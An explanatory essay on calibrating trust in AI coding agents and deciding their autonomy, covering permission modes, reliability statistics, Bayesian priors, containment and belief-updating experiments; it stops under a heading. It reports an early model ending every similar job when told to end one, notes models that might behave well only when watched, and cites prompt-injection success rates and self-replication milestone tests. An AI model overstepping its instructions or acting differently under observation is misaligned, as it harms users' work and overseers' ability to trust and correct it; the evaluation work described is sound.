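# How users and organisations calibrate trust in AI models and decide how much autonomy to grant

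## What it means to trust a model and to give it autonomy

People who work with AI models form opinions about which ones they can trust to work unsupervised. Those opinions matter most when the model is an *agent*, meaning it has tools that let it take actions such as running code or sending messages. An agent's *autonomy* is the range of actions it may take without a person approving each one. Researchers have studied how people trust machines since at least the 1970s, in places such as cockpits and control rooms, and people in ordinary offices now face the same problem.

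A small team that runs an online shop might pay for two coding models, A and B. Model A closes more of the hard tickets, while Model B closes fewer but seldom gets one wrong. The team wants one of them to push fixes to the live shop overnight, unsupervised, and has to decide which.

The case for A rests on *capability*, which is whether a model can do a task at all. The case for B rests on *reliability*, the probability that a system does its job without failure under stated conditions of use. A model can be very capable and still not be reliable enough. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, then reran them with nothing changed. At the median, 13% of the tasks came out differently the second time. Reliability also depends on the conditions of use. Every team has its own operational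 profile (how often each kind of task and condition occurs in its work), so a model that is reliable on one team's mix may not be on another's.

Reliability measures how often a model fails, but not how severe the failures are. Suppose model A fails on twenty tasks in a thousand, and each failure wastes half an hour of someone's time. Model B fails on two, and one of those failures erases the orders table in a database. Model B is more reliable, but it is worse to leave running unsupervised overnight because of its *tail risk*, the risk from failures that are rare but severe.

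*Alignment* is the degree to which a model is trying to do what its developers and users intend. The damage would look the same whether B wiped the table because it misread the database or because it put finishing the ticket ahead of an instruction to leave the table alone.

The AI company Anthropic wrote in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview that the model appeared to be the best-aligned it had released, but that it thought the model also carried the greatest alignment-related risk of any of its models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* calls this one of the most important admissions in the company's documents. Anthropic wrote that the model was far more capable than any earlier one and worked more autonomously, and explained the risk by comparing it to a mountain guide. A careful, seasoned guide can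 put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because a skilled guide takes them onto harder ground. The *Claude Mythos Preview system card* gives an example of this kind of danger. A researcher asked an early version of the model to end a single evaluation job, and it ended every similar job that any user was running, despite specific warnings to be careful. Anthropic calls this recklessness but adds that the word generally implies nothing about the model's internal reasoning.

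### Trust and reliance

*Trust* is a person's belief that a model will do what the person needs when the outcome is uncertain. *Reliance* is the behaviour of accepting the model's output or letting it act. Much of this vocabulary comes from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, and especially from Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004). They treat trust as an attitude that links a person's beliefs about a machine to what the person intends to do with it. The most widely used definition at the time, by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, instead made trust a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, whether or not one can monitor that party. Lee and See objected that defining trust as a readiness to act makes it impossible to separate from other things that drive action, such as workload or confidence in one's own skill. For example, an operator may trust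 a system but have no time to switch it on.

The same objection applies to coding agents. A *permission prompt* asks a person to approve one action before the agent takes it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. The 97% measures reliance, which presumably comes partly from trust. It also reflects that most prompts concern routine commands and, Anthropic suspects, that some people click without reading. Our team therefore can't infer its trust in A or B from its own click history. Experimenters avoid this problem by recording belief and choice separately. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people estimated an AI's accuracy and also chose, each time, between taking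 its answer and working alone.

*Calibrated trust* matches how well the model performs the task. *Over-trust* exceeds what the system can do and leads people to misuse it. *Under-trust*, which Lee and See call distrust, falls short of what the system can do and leads people to leave a useful system unused. Their example of over-trust is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its navigation system malfunctioned, and the crew did not step in as the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Their example of under-trust is paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

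Calibration alone isn't enough to choose between A and B. If the team thinks both are "pretty good", it may be roughly right about each and still have no basis for preferring one. Its trust lacks what Lee and See call resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of ability. They also describe specificity, which is how far trust is tied to one function, or to conditions at one moment, rather than to the whole system. A developer whose trust is specific might let A write tests freely but never work on a database migration.

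The team could base its trust on what Lee and See call performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the machine does and has done. Process is how it works and whether that suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended. The shop's ticket history is evidence of performance. There is little evidence of process, because nobody wrote the rules inside a neural network line by line and few people can read them. Purpose has become more complicated since Lee and See wrote in 2004. An autopilot had no aims apart from its designers', but training can leave an AI model with tendencies its developers never wanted, so the team has to consider the model's own aims as well as its developers' intentions.

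Lee and See report, from studies of trust between people, that trust with a single basis can be fragile, and that trust based on an understanding of motives is sturdier than trust based on past performance alone. Sturdier trust is not necessarily more accurate, because a user who wrongly believes that a model means well could keep trusting it through many failures.

In *Trust in automation*, Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed 101 papers of experiments from 2002 to 2013 to find out where differences in trust come from. They identified three layers of trust. Dispositional trust is a person's general readiness to trust automation, situational trust depends on the circumstances, including the task, and learned trust comes from experience with the system. Two developers can therefore look at the same logs for model A and disagree about how much to trust it, and the same developer can feel relaxed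 about using A for a refactoring job but nervous about using it for a payments fix.

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) found that trust varied with the situation among 20 computer science students who each did five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. When the agent had to write and send an email to a professor, average trust fell to 3.10 on a five-point scale and the wish for it to ask first rose to 4.65. Checking which file to hand in for a grade had higher stakes but did not produce the same reaction. The researchers think people withdraw trust more when an action is both irreversible and visible to others than when the stakes alone are high. With 20 students and only one task of that kind, the study offers only tentative evidence for this, but it is consistent with how software companies have set up their controls, which apply to kinds of action.

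### From approving each action to running unattended

Claude Code has six permission settings, which Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes in detail.

| Setting | What the agent does without a person's approval | What happens to everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Mostly reading | The user gets a permission prompt |
| Accept edits | Edits files and runs common file commands inside the project folder | The user gets a permission prompt |
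| Plan | Explores and writes a plan, but edits no source code | The user approves or rejects the plan, then picks a setting for carrying it out |
| Auto mode | Reads, edits inside the project folder, and does whatever an automated check lets through | The check blocks the action, and the agent looks for another way or asks |
| Don't ask | Reads, and does what someone has approved in advance | Claude Code refuses, without waiting for an answer |
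| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | A few actions still bring a prompt or a refusal |

The settings differ both in what they let an agent do and in when it must ask, so they can't be ranked on a single scale. "Don't ask" and "bypass permissions" can both run with nobody present, but "don't ask" lets the agent do far less. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the manual for its coding agent, Codex, describes a separate control for each. A sandbox enforced by the operating system limits what the agent can access, and an approval policy determines when it must stop and ask. By default, Codex can write only in its workspace and has no network access. A user can turn off approval requests entirely and still restrict the agent to reading.

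Codex can also send its approval requests to a second AI agent instead of the user. OpenAI calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant," and the sandbox's limits do stay the same. But autonomy concerns what an agent does without a person's approval, so the swap increases it.

In Claude Code, *auto mode* similarly replaces the user's review of each action with an automated check, though harmless reads and edits inside the project folder mostly skip it. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. In February 2026, new users still started out approving each action by hand. In August, Anthropic began making auto mode the default, and current versions start in it on every plan unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise.

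Even so, auto mode allows less by default than the shop team wants. It blocks production deploys and migrations unless the user has specifically allowed them. Anthropic warns in its manual that the mode "does not guarantee safety", and still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production themselves. Before A or B can change the live shop overnight, somebody on the team has to judge whether the hours saved are worth the failures that might result, and then write a rule that permits the changes.

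It also matters whether someone is around to intervene. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) argues that people can oversee an agent well without approving each step, as long as they can step in when something important is at stake. A developer can do that while auto mode runs in the next window, but not while asleep.

### A model version inside a harness

The team always uses A and B through a *harness*, such as Claude Code or Codex, which is the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions, memory and permissions. A brand name also covers many model versions, and a newer version isn't better at everything. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an outside benchmark for prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material that an agent reads), but did slightly worse than the earlier Mythos Preview in alignment tests.

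In the spring of 2026, Anthropic changed the harness around its models but not the models themselves. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a run of complaints to three changes in the company's products. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning. On March 26, it shipped a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour, so the model kept working with less and less memory of why it was doing what it did. On April 16, it told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words, and broader tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. Anthropic's internal tests did not reproduce the complaints at first. Developers who called the same models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

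Despite that episode, recent evidence suggests that the harness affects success rates less than the model does. Earlier comparisons did show large gaps between harnesses. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, another coding benchmark, in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. But most such figures come from single runs, without reruns to show how much scores vary by chance. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found gaps of 0 to 8 points for the same model and could distinguish only the largest from chance, although the tokens (units of text) used per solved task differed by up to 40 times. When Liu and Han ran repeated tests, swapping the harness changed about as many outcomes as running the same harness again, and no harness led across all seven models.

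Averages hide differences between particular pairings of harness and model. In Liu and Han's tests, the open-source harness OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below two other harnesses with one model, but 14 points above one of them with a different model. A team that uses only one pairing could see a similar gap. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three models in three harnesses on 642 tasks. The task explained 32% of the variation in outcomes, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%, which is a good reason to consider which tasks to trust a model with before choosing the model.

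These all measure whether the job got done. For a live system, what the harness prevents matters at least as much, and changing its settings can make a large difference. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm hired by Anthropic, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through 72 prompt-injection scenarios, ten times each. The attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex had full access and 5.83% when its automatic reviewer was on. Anthropic published the figures to show its own product in a better light, and OpenAI has since updated the reviewer, so the ranking of the two companies deserves some suspicion. That concern applies less to the comparison between the two Codex settings, since both used the same model.

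A published safety score may also describe a set-up that few customers use. OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model and reports in *GPT‑6 Astra* that it produced fewer misaligned outcomes than any other leading model tested. OpenAI ran that comparison in a generic harness, without the automatic review and confirmation rules that Codex users normally have. This is fairer to the competing models, but buyers have to guess how the finished product behaves.

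The shop team would therefore be trusting one version of A or B, in one harness, with one set of permissions. Its experience is with that combination, which may not last long, since popular harnesses have more than two releases a day, by a count that Liu and Han cite. Before letting one model deploy at night while the other waits for approval, the team needs to know how it formed its opinion of each, why that opinion is so hard to verify, and what evidence would justify treating the two differently. The evidence it most likely already has is a *clean record*, a run of observed uses with no known failure.

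## What a record of past success can show about rare failures

A clean record is much stronger evidence against high failure rates than against low ones. Suppose the shop team has run model B for 750 sessions without a disastrous failure, such as erasing the orders table. Let p be the chance of such a failure in any one session. If the sessions are independent, the chance of n sessions in a row without one is (1 − p)ⁿ.

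Statisticians usually summarise a run like this with a 95% upper limit, the failure rate at which a clean run of that length would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 750 sessions, the record rules out only failure rates above roughly 0.4%, or 1 in 250.

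Doctors call the approximation the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of it when many were claiming no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. They credit the rule to the statistician Hanley and recommend it for series of more than 30 cases.

A model that never fails could easily produce 750 clean sessions, and so could one that fails once in 1,000, so the limit is not an estimate of the failure rate. It also does not mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is lower, because that chance depends in part on what the team had reason to believe before it started counting.

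If the team runs ten sessions a night, low limits take a long time to reach:

| Upper limit on the failure rate | Clean sessions needed | Time at ten a night |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 30 nights |
| 1 in 250 | 748 | 75 nights |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 10 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 8 years |

Even the last row leaves room for considerable risk. A model that erases the table once in 10,000 sessions on average has a 31% chance of doing so at least once in a year if it runs ten sessions a night.

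### Using clean records to choose between two models

Suppose that model B causes a disaster once in 1,000 sessions and model A once in 2,000. The chance of 750 clean sessions is about 47% for B (0.999⁷⁵⁰) and about 69% for A (0.9995⁷⁵⁰), so A is only about 1.5 times as likely as B to produce a clean record. Someone who saw that record without knowing which model had produced it, and who started at even odds, should be 59% confident that it was A. If both models have 750 clean sessions, the records give no reason to prefer either.

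A longer clean run would be more informative, but the team probably wouldn't get one. It takes about 6,000 clean sessions to favour the lower rate by a factor of 20, and a model that fails once in 2,000 sessions has only a 5% chance of getting through that many. In practice, the team would have to compare how often the two models fail. The standard formula for the number of sessions each model needs is

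n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The test needs about 47,000 sessions with each model, or 13 years at ten a night. By then the team could expect about 47 disasters from B and 24 from A.

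Upper limits are a poor substitute for that comparison. If B has 750 sessions without a failure and A has 75, their limits are about 0.4% and 4%, but the tenfold gap reflects how much the team has used each model, not how safe it is. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that using the rule of three to compare medical interventions can produce incoherent assessments, because the rule is deliberately pessimistic and the pessimism compounds when someone combines several such figures.

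### What the arithmetic assumes

All of these numbers depend on the sessions being independent, and an AI model's sessions often aren't. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three models read the official hazard statements for nine chemicals from saved web pages, ten times per chemical. One model, GPT-5-mini, made no mistakes in 90 runs. If the runs were independent, the upper limit on its failure rate would be about 3%. If a model that reads a page correctly once will always read it correctly, the experiment contains only nine separate tests, and the limit is 28%. The right limit is probably between the two. Gemini-2.5-Flash failed seven times, all on the same chemical.

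The shop's sessions might cluster in the same way. If 600 of the 750 were small text changes to product pages, the team learned little from the last few hundred of those. Failures can also happen together, for example when an outside service changes its data format and every session that uses it fails on the same night.

The arithmetic also assumes that future work will resemble past work. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that a model has no single reliability, because two people can run exactly the same software and one of them may send it far more of the inputs that trigger its faults. In the simplest case, the chance of failure is a weighted sum:

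chance of failure = Σ (how often task x occurs) × (chance of failing on x)

The weights are the operational profile, and they can matter a lot. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. A user whose work is 90% like the first set and 10% like the second would get correct answers about 87% of the time, while a user with the opposite mix would get them about 59% of the time.

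For the shop team, the weights determine how much of the record is relevant. If only one session in 50 touches the database, then about 15 of the 750 sessions could have erased the orders table, and 15 clean sessions give an upper limit of 18% on the failure rate for database sessions. The overall limit of 1 in 250 holds as long as the mix of sessions stays the same, so it would no longer apply if the team gave the model more database work because of its record.

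Granting autonomy can change the conditions. If a developer was approving each action during the 750 sessions, the record describes the model and the developer together. The developer may have rejected a bad command without thinking of it as a failure, and nobody will be there to reject a similar one overnight. A model might also behave well only in some conditions, such as when it appears to be under observation. Attackers' inputs don't come from a normal workload, and Zhao points out that attackers can adapt to a system's defences, so a failure rate measured in ordinary use doesn't bound the risk from prompt injection.

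Users can phrase or format the same task in different ways. Zhao cites experiments in which changing a prompt's formatting, but not its meaning, moved one older model's accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points. The experiments show that testing one version of a request isn't enough, though they don't show how often real users run into such differences.

A team with a clean record may also have missed some failures. If its checks catch only a fraction d of them, the record limits the rate of detected failures, d × p, and the limit on p itself rises to about 3/(n × d). If the checks catch half of all failures, the limit doubles from 1 in 250 to 1 in 125. An empty orders table is hard to miss, but a fix that rounds some refunds the wrong way could go unnoticed for months. Collecting more data doesn't correct a biased check. Zhao notes that human raters disagree, that users report only some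 problems, and that AI models used as judges have biases of their own, including a preference for their own output.

Finally, the arithmetic assumes that the system stays the same. Zhao counts the model's weights, system prompt, retrieved material, filters and request routing as parts of the system under assessment, and a change to any of them can invalidate earlier evidence. A strict team would start counting again after every change. Popular harnesses change so often that the 75 nights needed to collect 750 sessions would span over 150 releases. Most of these releases presumably do not affect the risk of losing a table, but the team cannot easily tell which ones do.

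### Looking for faults and deciding whether to accept a system

Running more ordinary sessions is a slow way to find rare failures. The team could instead write tests meant to provoke them, such as a migration script with an ambiguous table name or a ticket that asks for something the rules forbid. Zhao calls this debug testing and distinguishes it from acceptance testing, in which testers treat the system as if it were already in use and check whether its failure rate is low enough. Zhao compares debug testing to a driving instructor making a learner repeat the manoeuvres that go badly, and acceptance testing to an examiner following a set route meant to resemble ordinary driving.

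The number of faults that debug testing finds is a poor guide to how often a system fails. The best-known evidence is Edward Adams's 1984 study of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Zhao calculates that removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that shows up every five years prevents 0.2.

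Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control*, broke Adams's data down further. The two rarest groups of faults accounted for 61.6% of the fixes but only 2.9% of the failures a typical user would see. The two most frequent groups accounted for 1.4% of the fixes and 53.7% of the failures. They concluded that tests drawn from realistic use improve reliability about 21 times as efficiently as tests designed to cover every path through the code. They were promoting a development method built on such tests, but the pattern in the fault data was very similar across all nine of the products Adams studied.

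That argument counts every failure equally, which is wrong when a rare failure can be severe. Boehm and Basili (2001), in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, report that about 0.3% of the defects in nine large IBM products caused about 90% of the downtime. A fault that appears once in 5,000 years barely affects a shop's failure rate, but it matters if it loses every order. Among 5,000 shops, that fault would appear about once a year, so a team can learn from other customers' incident reports about severe failures that would almost certainly never appear in its own record.

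Testers can combine the two kinds of testing if they know how far their tests depart from normal use. Suppose the team runs 500 test sessions that involve database migrations and 500 that don't, although only 2% of its real sessions involve a migration. If the model fails in three of the migration tests and none of the others, the weighted estimate of its failure rate is 0.02 × 3/500, or about 1 in 8,300. That estimate is fragile because it assumes the model never fails in sessions without migrations, and 500 clean sessions can't rule out a failure rate as high as 1 in 167. Zhao adds that no weighting can make up for kinds of work that the tests left out. Researchers also have sampling methods for estimating how often a model produces very rare outputs.

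### When a failure takes several steps

Some harms require a series of events, so testers can examine each step separately. Developers do this when they test whether an agent could carry out a dangerous task, such as setting up computing infrastructure for itself. Complete successes are rare, so testers divide the task into milestones, start the agent from a prepared position at each one, and run it several times. If it fails every time, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) call the result a clean sheet in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*. Failure is reassuring in these tests because success would mean that the agent could do harm.

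One paper examines what a record of repeated failure shows about an agent that can keep trying. It uses a published result in which two older Google models, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra, each failed ten times at each of four milestones. Counting each try at one milestone as an attempt, the paper calculates how many attempts such an agent could make before the chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The answer is 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if it keeps its progress.

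After 40 failures in a row, an agent's success rate at each milestone could still be about 8.8%, since an agent with that rate would fail 40 times running 2.5% of the time. If failure erases progress, the agent needs four successes in a row, and the chance of that from any given starting point is 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 16,600. A series of 169 attempts contains 166 possible starting points, and adding their chances gives a risk of just under 1%. If the agent keeps its progress, it needs any four successes, and the chance of getting them passes 1% at the eleventh attempt, so the limit is 10. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used a computer-assisted calculation to raise the limit of 169 to 185, but the limit of 10 is exact and can't be raised.

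Both answers require that the agent's chance of success at a milestone never rises above the rate in the tests, whatever has happened before. The tests can't establish this, because an agent might learn from its failures, find a route that skips a milestone, or reach a milestone in a better position than the one the testers prepared. The calculation can also be wrong if success at different milestones has a shared cause. For example, if a hidden condition, present 9% of the time, guarantees success at both milestones of a task, each milestone on its own appears to have a 9% success rate. Multiplying those rates gives a 0.8% chance of passing both in two attempts, but the real chance is 9%.

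Only part of this carries over to accidents. An agent pursuing a dangerous task tries again after each failure and has to pass the milestones in order. Nobody is trying to erase the shop's orders table, and the events that lead to its loss could happen in any order. Many accidents also take only one step, such as a bad command, so it doesn't matter whether progress persists. People may also notice a near miss and fix its cause.

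The distinction between lost and retained progress is still useful for a system that runs every night. Suppose that losing the orders for good requires a failed backup, a password with too much access and a badly written migration. If the team rebuilds the agent's environment and checks the backup each evening, all three have to go wrong on the same night. If the team does neither, a backup that failed in March and a password that was given too much access in May will both still be in place when the bad migration runs in June. No orders would have been lost before then, so the record of past success would not show that the risk had grown.

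### Why testing alone can't establish very low failure rates

Aircraft and nuclear engineers encountered these problems decades ago, with much stricter requirements. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours on average, or more than a million years, before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies at once until the first failure would still take about 114 years, and a reliable estimate would take longer because it requires more than one failure.

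Even if engineers fix each fault as it appears and project the improvement forward, reaching the required reliability can still take an impractical amount of testing. Butler and Finelli tried this approach with published data on six programs. In one, removing the first six bugs had cut the chance of failure per input from 98% to less than 0.1%. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required level once its 23rd bug was removed, but finding that bug would take about 340,000 years of testing. Across the six programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. The faults that cause frequent failures appear early, so each later fault takes longer to find, and removing it lowers the failure rate by less.

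Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a period without failure. For an observer who starts with no relevant knowledge, the chance that a system will run for a further time t after running without failure for a time t₀ is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the chance of no failure is one half. After 750 clean sessions with Model B, the team would have a 50% chance of another 750 and only a 17% chance of a clean year at ten sessions a night. The observer would need to have already seen a billion hours without failure to have an even chance of seeing another billion.

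A coding team doesn't need one-in-a-billion reliability, and testing may be able to show the lower levels it does need. The team could run 300 sessions in each of 100 copies of the shop, reaching the table's 30,000 sessions in weeks or days. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to their earlier argument and objected to readers who had taken it to set a fixed numerical limit. What testing can establish depends on the system and on how much testing people can do. They wrote that cheap computing had made very large simulated tests possible, but that the doubt was now whether the test environment and the check for failures could be trusted. The coding team would face the same problem, because a copied shop has no real customers and somebody would have to check the results of 30,000 sessions.

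The required level also depends on the organisation. A small shop with good backups might tolerate one disaster in 10,000 sessions. At that rate, a developer whose agent ran a million sessions a day would see 100 disasters a day, although it would also find out about them much sooner.

### Adding other evidence to testing

Everyone who chooses a coding model already has some relevant knowledge, and Bayesian statistics lets them include it. In the simplest version of Littlewood and Strigini's model, an observer's prior belief (what the observer thinks before seeing the record) counts as b extra sessions without failure. After t₀ clean sessions, the chance of t more is then (b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t). If the team had good reason to treat its prior knowledge as equivalent to 30,000 clean sessions, its chance of a clean year would rise from 17% to 89%.

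But the 750 real sessions would then hardly matter, because the chance would have been 89% without them. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of an observer who wants to be able to expect a million hours without failure but can test for only a thousand. The observer must be almost certain of the million hours before testing begins. Prior knowledge can therefore support a strong conclusion only if separate evidence supports that knowledge.

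*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that people should still use what they already know, especially when no failure has occurred, partly because there is no neutral way to represent ignorance. After 750 clean sessions, one standard "ignorance" prior gives an average failure rate of 1 in 752 and another gives 1 in 1,502. The paper also warns that deliberately cautious figures can backfire in later decisions, concluding that "it is better to be candid than conservative". For the shop team, candour would mean writing down what it believes about each model and why, so that others can dispute it.

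A developer's earlier models are an obvious source of prior knowledge about a new one. If the previous n models all met some standard, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2), according to a formula that Littlewood and Strigini use. After five good models, that chance is 6/7, or about 86%, which is useful but leaves a one-in-seven chance that the new model falls short. The formula also assumes that the new model is similar enough to the old ones for their record to apply, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

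In other fields, engineers build up trust by changing one part of a proven design at a time. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that this works well for software, because a repair can introduce new faults, and in some large systems a fix eventually becomes as likely to do harm as good. This approach should work even less well for retrained AI models, because retraining can alter a model's behaviour on every task.

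Zhao lists Bayesian methods for carrying evidence from one version to the next, including one that Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and Zhao published in 2020 for systems whose replacement is "thought to be better". The basic idea is to treat the old record as evidence about the new version only to the extent that the update hasn't made things worse. Suppose the team knows that the old version failed once in 10,000 sessions. It is 90% confident that the new version is just as safe, and it gives a 10% chance to the possibility that the update has broken something. After 300 clean sessions with the new version, Bayes' rule gives these results:

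| If a broken version would fail | Chance that it is broken, before | After 300 clean sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 sessions | 10% | 0.6% |
| Once in 1,000 sessions | 10% | 8% |

A month of failure-free nights after an update is therefore good evidence that nothing has gone badly wrong, but it is little evidence about whether a rare failure has become ten times as common. For that, the team has to rely on its 90% confidence, which needs support from other evidence, such as the developer's tests of the new version.

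Evidence about a system's design can help too, especially when part of the system is simple. *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems* (Burns and Littlewood) develops an approach that combines two different channels, one of which has a very low failure rate. In the original version, the other channel is simple enough that it may have no faults. Disaster occurs only if both channels fail, and the simple one can fail only if it contains a fault. If the first channel fails once in 1,000 uses and there is a 90% chance that the second is faultless, the combined failure rate is at most about 1 in 10,000, without anyone having to measure how often the two fail together. A second AI model wouldn't be simple enough to serve as the second channel, but a short permission rule that blocks deletion of the orders table might be.

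Using several AI models to check each other is less dependable, because they can fail on the same inputs. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Combining the programs improved reliability, but by much less than if their failures had been independent. Tunctürk and colleagues combined their three models by majority vote, which protected against the weakest model but did not clearly beat the best one alone.

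The other option is to depend less on the system's reliability. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. Any further safety a plant needed had to come from separate protection. The equivalent for an AI agent is containment, meaning limits on what it can reach and damage.

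Containment has to cover several kinds of failure, and one layer doesn't always catch what another misses. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose separate checks on whether an agent's plan follows its instructions, whether conditions are suitable for acting, and whether each action is safe as the agent carries it out. All three have to hold, so if each check fails once in 1,000 runs, the whole system could fail as often as three times in 1,000. They acknowledge that nobody has solved how to estimate those rates from runs that aren't independent, or how to keep the guarantees valid as conditions change.

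Hard limits on an agent's access depend less on estimates of its failure rate. If the agent's database account has no permission to delete or overwrite orders, and the team regularly practises restoring a backup, the most damage the agent could do in one night is much smaller, whichever model is running. A record of 750 sessions without a failure could then be enough evidence, because the team could tolerate a higher failure rate.

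## Experiments on how people form beliefs about an AI's reliability

Few people calculate a model's failure rate before deciding how much to trust it. Most form an impression from watching it get some things right and others wrong. In a laboratory, experimenters can set in advance how often the AI is right and compare people's impressions with that rate.

Biswas and colleagues ran an experiment in which 240 adults in the United States worked with an AI assistant on three tasks: checking sentences for grammatical errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The researchers scripted the AI's answers so that it was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Each person did ten trials of each task, with the tasks in one of six orders.

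Before each task, participants estimated how likely the AI was to be right, from 0 to 100, and how confident they were in their own ability. On every trial they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and gave new estimates.

Participants carried some of their belief about the AI's reliability from one task to the next. When someone's belief was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their starting belief in the next was 3 to 4 points higher. The AI's actual accuracy in the earlier task did not help predict this starting belief once the researchers accounted for the participant's belief at the end of that task.

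Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as a departure from rationality, which seems too strict. As far as participants knew, one system was doing all three tasks, and a system that is good at one thing is often good at others. Some of the carry-over may also reflect temperament. Starting belief was about 8 points higher for each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation, and trusting people would probably give higher numbers both at the end of one task and at the start of the next, whatever they had seen. The best evidence that experience itself carries over comes from the random order of the tasks. When the researchers left out participants' own estimates, the AI's accuracy in the previous task predicted their starting belief in the next one.

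### What "half the rate" means

Within each task, beliefs moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule implies. The researchers used a Beta-Binomial model, which treats a belief as if it came from an imagined record of successes and failures. Suppose a developer thinks an AI has a 60% chance of being right, and holds that belief as firmly as if it had answered ten questions and got six right. The correct change after each new answer is

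change in belief = (outcome − current belief) / (n₀ + t)

Here the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, n₀ is the size of the imagined record (ten), and t is the number of real answers seen so far, including the new one. If the first answer is right, belief should rise by (1 − 0.6)/11, or 3.6 points. If it is wrong, belief should fall by 5.5 points. The participants' steps were about 0.52 times as large as the model's:

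| What the developer sees | Belief before | After, by Bayes' rule | After, at 0.52 of that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One right answer | 60% | 63.6% | 61.9% |
| One wrong answer | 60% | 54.5% | 57.2% |
| Ten answers, three of them right | 60% | 45% | 52% |

The last row matches the grammar task, where the AI's true accuracy was 30%. After ten answers, this developer would be too optimistic even if they updated perfectly, and more so if they updated slowly.

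Participants' own predictions served as the benchmark. Before each task, they said what they would believe if the AI's next answer was right and if it was wrong. Someone who predicted moving from 60% to about 64% after a right answer, or to about 55% after a wrong one, was treating the belief as if it were based on ten earlier answers. People moved about half as far as their predictions implied. Some predictions made no sense, such as a belief that would rise after a wrong answer, and the strictest screening left 3,430 updates to analyse. Looser screening kept up to 6,560, and in those analyses people moved 0.47 to 0.49 times as far as their predictions implied.

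Beliefs also predicted whether people let the AI answer. When the researchers analysed belief and self-confidence together, 10 points more belief in the AI went with about 21% higher odds of doing so, and 10 points more self-confidence went with about 14% lower odds. The researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random, so the figures don't prove that belief caused the choice, though that is the natural interpretation.

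### How people react to mistakes

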